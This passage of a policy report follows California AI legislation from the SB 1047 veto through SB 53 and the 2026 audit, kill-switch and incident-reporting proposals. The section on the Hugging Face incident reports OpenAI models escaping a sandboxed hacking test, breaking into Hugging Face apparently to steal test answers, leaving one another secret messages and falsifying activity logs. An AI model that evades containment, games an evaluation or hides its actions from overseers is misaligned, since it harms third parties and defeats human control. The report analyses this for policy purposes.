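The word "burden" does not appear in Newsom's veto message. It is a fair paraphrase of his remarks about stringent standards and innovation, but it makes the companies' costs sound more central than they were. Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did so to introduce his responsibility to regulate the industry, not to justify the veto. At the Salesforce conference, he had come closer to citing the state's lead as a reason to veto the bill.

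"Too broad" covers only half of Newsom's criticism. He also thought the bill was too narrow to catch dangerous small models, and Roth and Davis quoted that passage further down. They reported that he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but left out his statement that California might need to act alone. They did repeat OpenAI's view that the federal government should handle AI regulation, so a reader could easily have assumed that Newsom agreed with OpenAI. The story included his full message, so anyone who read on could correct that impression.

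Roth and Davis improved on The Verge's earlier story about the bill's passage by giving the cost thresholds, an important detail. They quoted Wiener's criticism of the veto, statements from Google and Meta welcoming it, and Amodei's favourable view of the amended bill.

The Verge reported both sides' views, but mostly at different times. Davis's August story focused on OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply, Lovely concentrated on supporters in September, and the veto story returned to the companies' views. Davis, Lovely and Roth reported the claim that the bill threatened open-source AI, but they didn't explain which part of that claim the August amendments had addressed, as Brookings did two days before the veto.

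## SB 53: the transparency law of 2025 and its first year

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but leaves the content of the plan mostly to them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked another company, and state officials concluded that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it.

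### From the expert report to the final vote

The experts Newsom enlisted on the day he vetoed SB 1047 became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

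The group wanted companies to disclose more of what they know about their models' risks. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The report also supported incident reporting, broader whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of safety practices.

Wiener's new bill began the year as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July he expanded it to carry out much of what the report recommended, adding requirements for published safety plans, incident reports and, from 2030, independent audits.

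The legislature then weakened the bill in amendments dated 5 September, eight days before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists the concessions to opponents. Among them:

- The independent audits disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
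- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and would send the state confidential summaries instead.

The committee called the amended bill "very light-touch" and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The long list of supporters is therefore weak evidence that all of them backed the final text. The Senate approved the bill 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

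Wiener defended the compromise in 2026, telling KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign".

### What the law requires

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. SB 1047 used the same number, but SB 53 drops the earlier bill's cost threshold and sorts companies by revenue instead. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

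From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

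Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover the risks of models they use internally. Developers must review it every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

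Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. A smaller company's report must contain little more than contact details, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain the redactions.

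Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

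SB 53 also creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to the resources needed for AI research. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to file a required report, making a materially false statement or not following the company's own framework. This penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but does not face the fine.

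### How it compares with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No general duty; large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Liability | Up to 10 percent of training computing cost for a first violation, 30 percent for a later one, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
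| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models under its control | No requirement |
| Disclosure | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions; incidents within 72 hours | Framework and model reports, with redactions; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk |

The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. That is a fair summary, but SB 53 also turns a company's published promises into legal duties, which gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 leaves other law in place, so someone harmed by a careless developer could still sue for negligence.

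### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, supported SB 53. In a letter quoted by the committee, the company welcomed the bill's use of disclosure requirements instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates." It acknowledged that it and other leading developers already did much of what SB 53 required, but argued that the law would still matter because companies under competitive pressure could otherwise cut back on safety work and disclosure.

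OpenAI lobbied against the bill. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a much narrower version of this idea, letting the state accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. The European code does not count. Also in August 2025, Meta launched a political fund to influence AI legislation in California.

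The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to judging developers by their size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The governor's experts had made the same point, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the trade groups overstated the exemption for smaller developers when they wrote that the bill covered frontier models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic information.

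### The Verge's signing story

Hayden Field wrote The Verge's story on the signing, *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. She explained the law's provisions on published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and described how Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had responded to the bill.

Field's account of SB 1047 contains a significant error. She wrote that the bill would have required "all AI developers" to test for specific risks, especially developers whose models cost $100 million or more to train. Only developers above the bill's cost and computing thresholds would have had to test. Her wording makes the vetoed bill sound far broader than it was and repeats its opponents' most common misunderstanding.

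She also wrote that third-party evaluations "didn't make it into the report", apparently meaning the bill. The experts' report had supported independent evaluation, and the legislature removed the audits from the bill.

Field was right to be cautious about the frameworks. She noted that companies opposed to regulation often propose voluntary frameworks, which carry few if any penalties. But she did not explain that SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for violating its own framework.

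### The Hugging Face incident

The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its latest model release. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

A more serious test of the law followed in July. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but they found a way onto it and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

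A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody had reported any. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This category does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

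Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, noted that OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the law's exclusion for certain evaluations arguably did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore too definite in stating that the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought a material increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to show. In July they were also unsure whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

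In late August, the AI evaluation group METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. The case for deception is therefore stronger than it looked in July, but the question of catastrophic risk remains open. Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information, because the law requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

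METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. They agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated the incident or fixed its security failures. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He may well be right, because the earlier bill required companies to report serious failures of their controls even if nobody was hurt, and it had no exception for tests. But the failure had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that too. The bill's yearly audits could also have helped, although an auditor might not have looked at this test.

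Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. He still called SB 53 strong when KQED asked him after the hack. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September he joined lawmakers from New York and Illinois in urging AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

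The incident exposed a weakness in the reasoning behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that legislators can use to write better rules. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's expert group, co-wrote the report. In this case the most important evidence reached the public through the victim, the company responsible and researchers the company had chosen to admit. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Arnold and Llerena found that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

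### What OpenAI asked for

A month after the disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both proposals cover the stage at which OpenAI's own models had escaped.

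Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Most startups would avoid these costs if the new rules applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does.

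### Audits, a kill switch and Newsom's change of course

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. The scheme is voluntary, according to the California Senate's press release on the signing. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. The two laws make trustworthy audits easier to obtain, but neither mandates the yearly audits that SB 1047 would have required.

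Newsom went further on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider four ideas:

- placing independent verifiers inside the largest developers' labs
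- having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks and reports
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- making companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model

Kuang (2026) observed in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the shutdown requirement. But the order only set deadlines and asked for advice, so it placed no new duty on any developer.

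The recommendations, published on 18 November, were tougher than the order's questions. They propose that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. State officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the recommendations as an extension of existing policy, but they would reverse the central choice in SB 53, which was to let companies write their own standards. The shutdown power also goes beyond the final text of SB 1047, which would have required the attorney general to ask a judge for an order.

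None of this is law yet. On 1 December, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He said he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing, and he thought the bills could pass within a few months. His term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them.

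### Federal preemption

The federal government could still override California's rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that called for national AI standards and directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reported. KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* listed exemptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. SB 53 does not clearly fit any of them.

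An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid, or Congress would have to pass a statute overriding it. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for such a statute, which would preempt nearly all state AI laws. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called the plan "essentially a wish list" for a divided Congress. According to Mission Local, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in September. California was still treating SB 53 as binding in November. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides any city or county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025.
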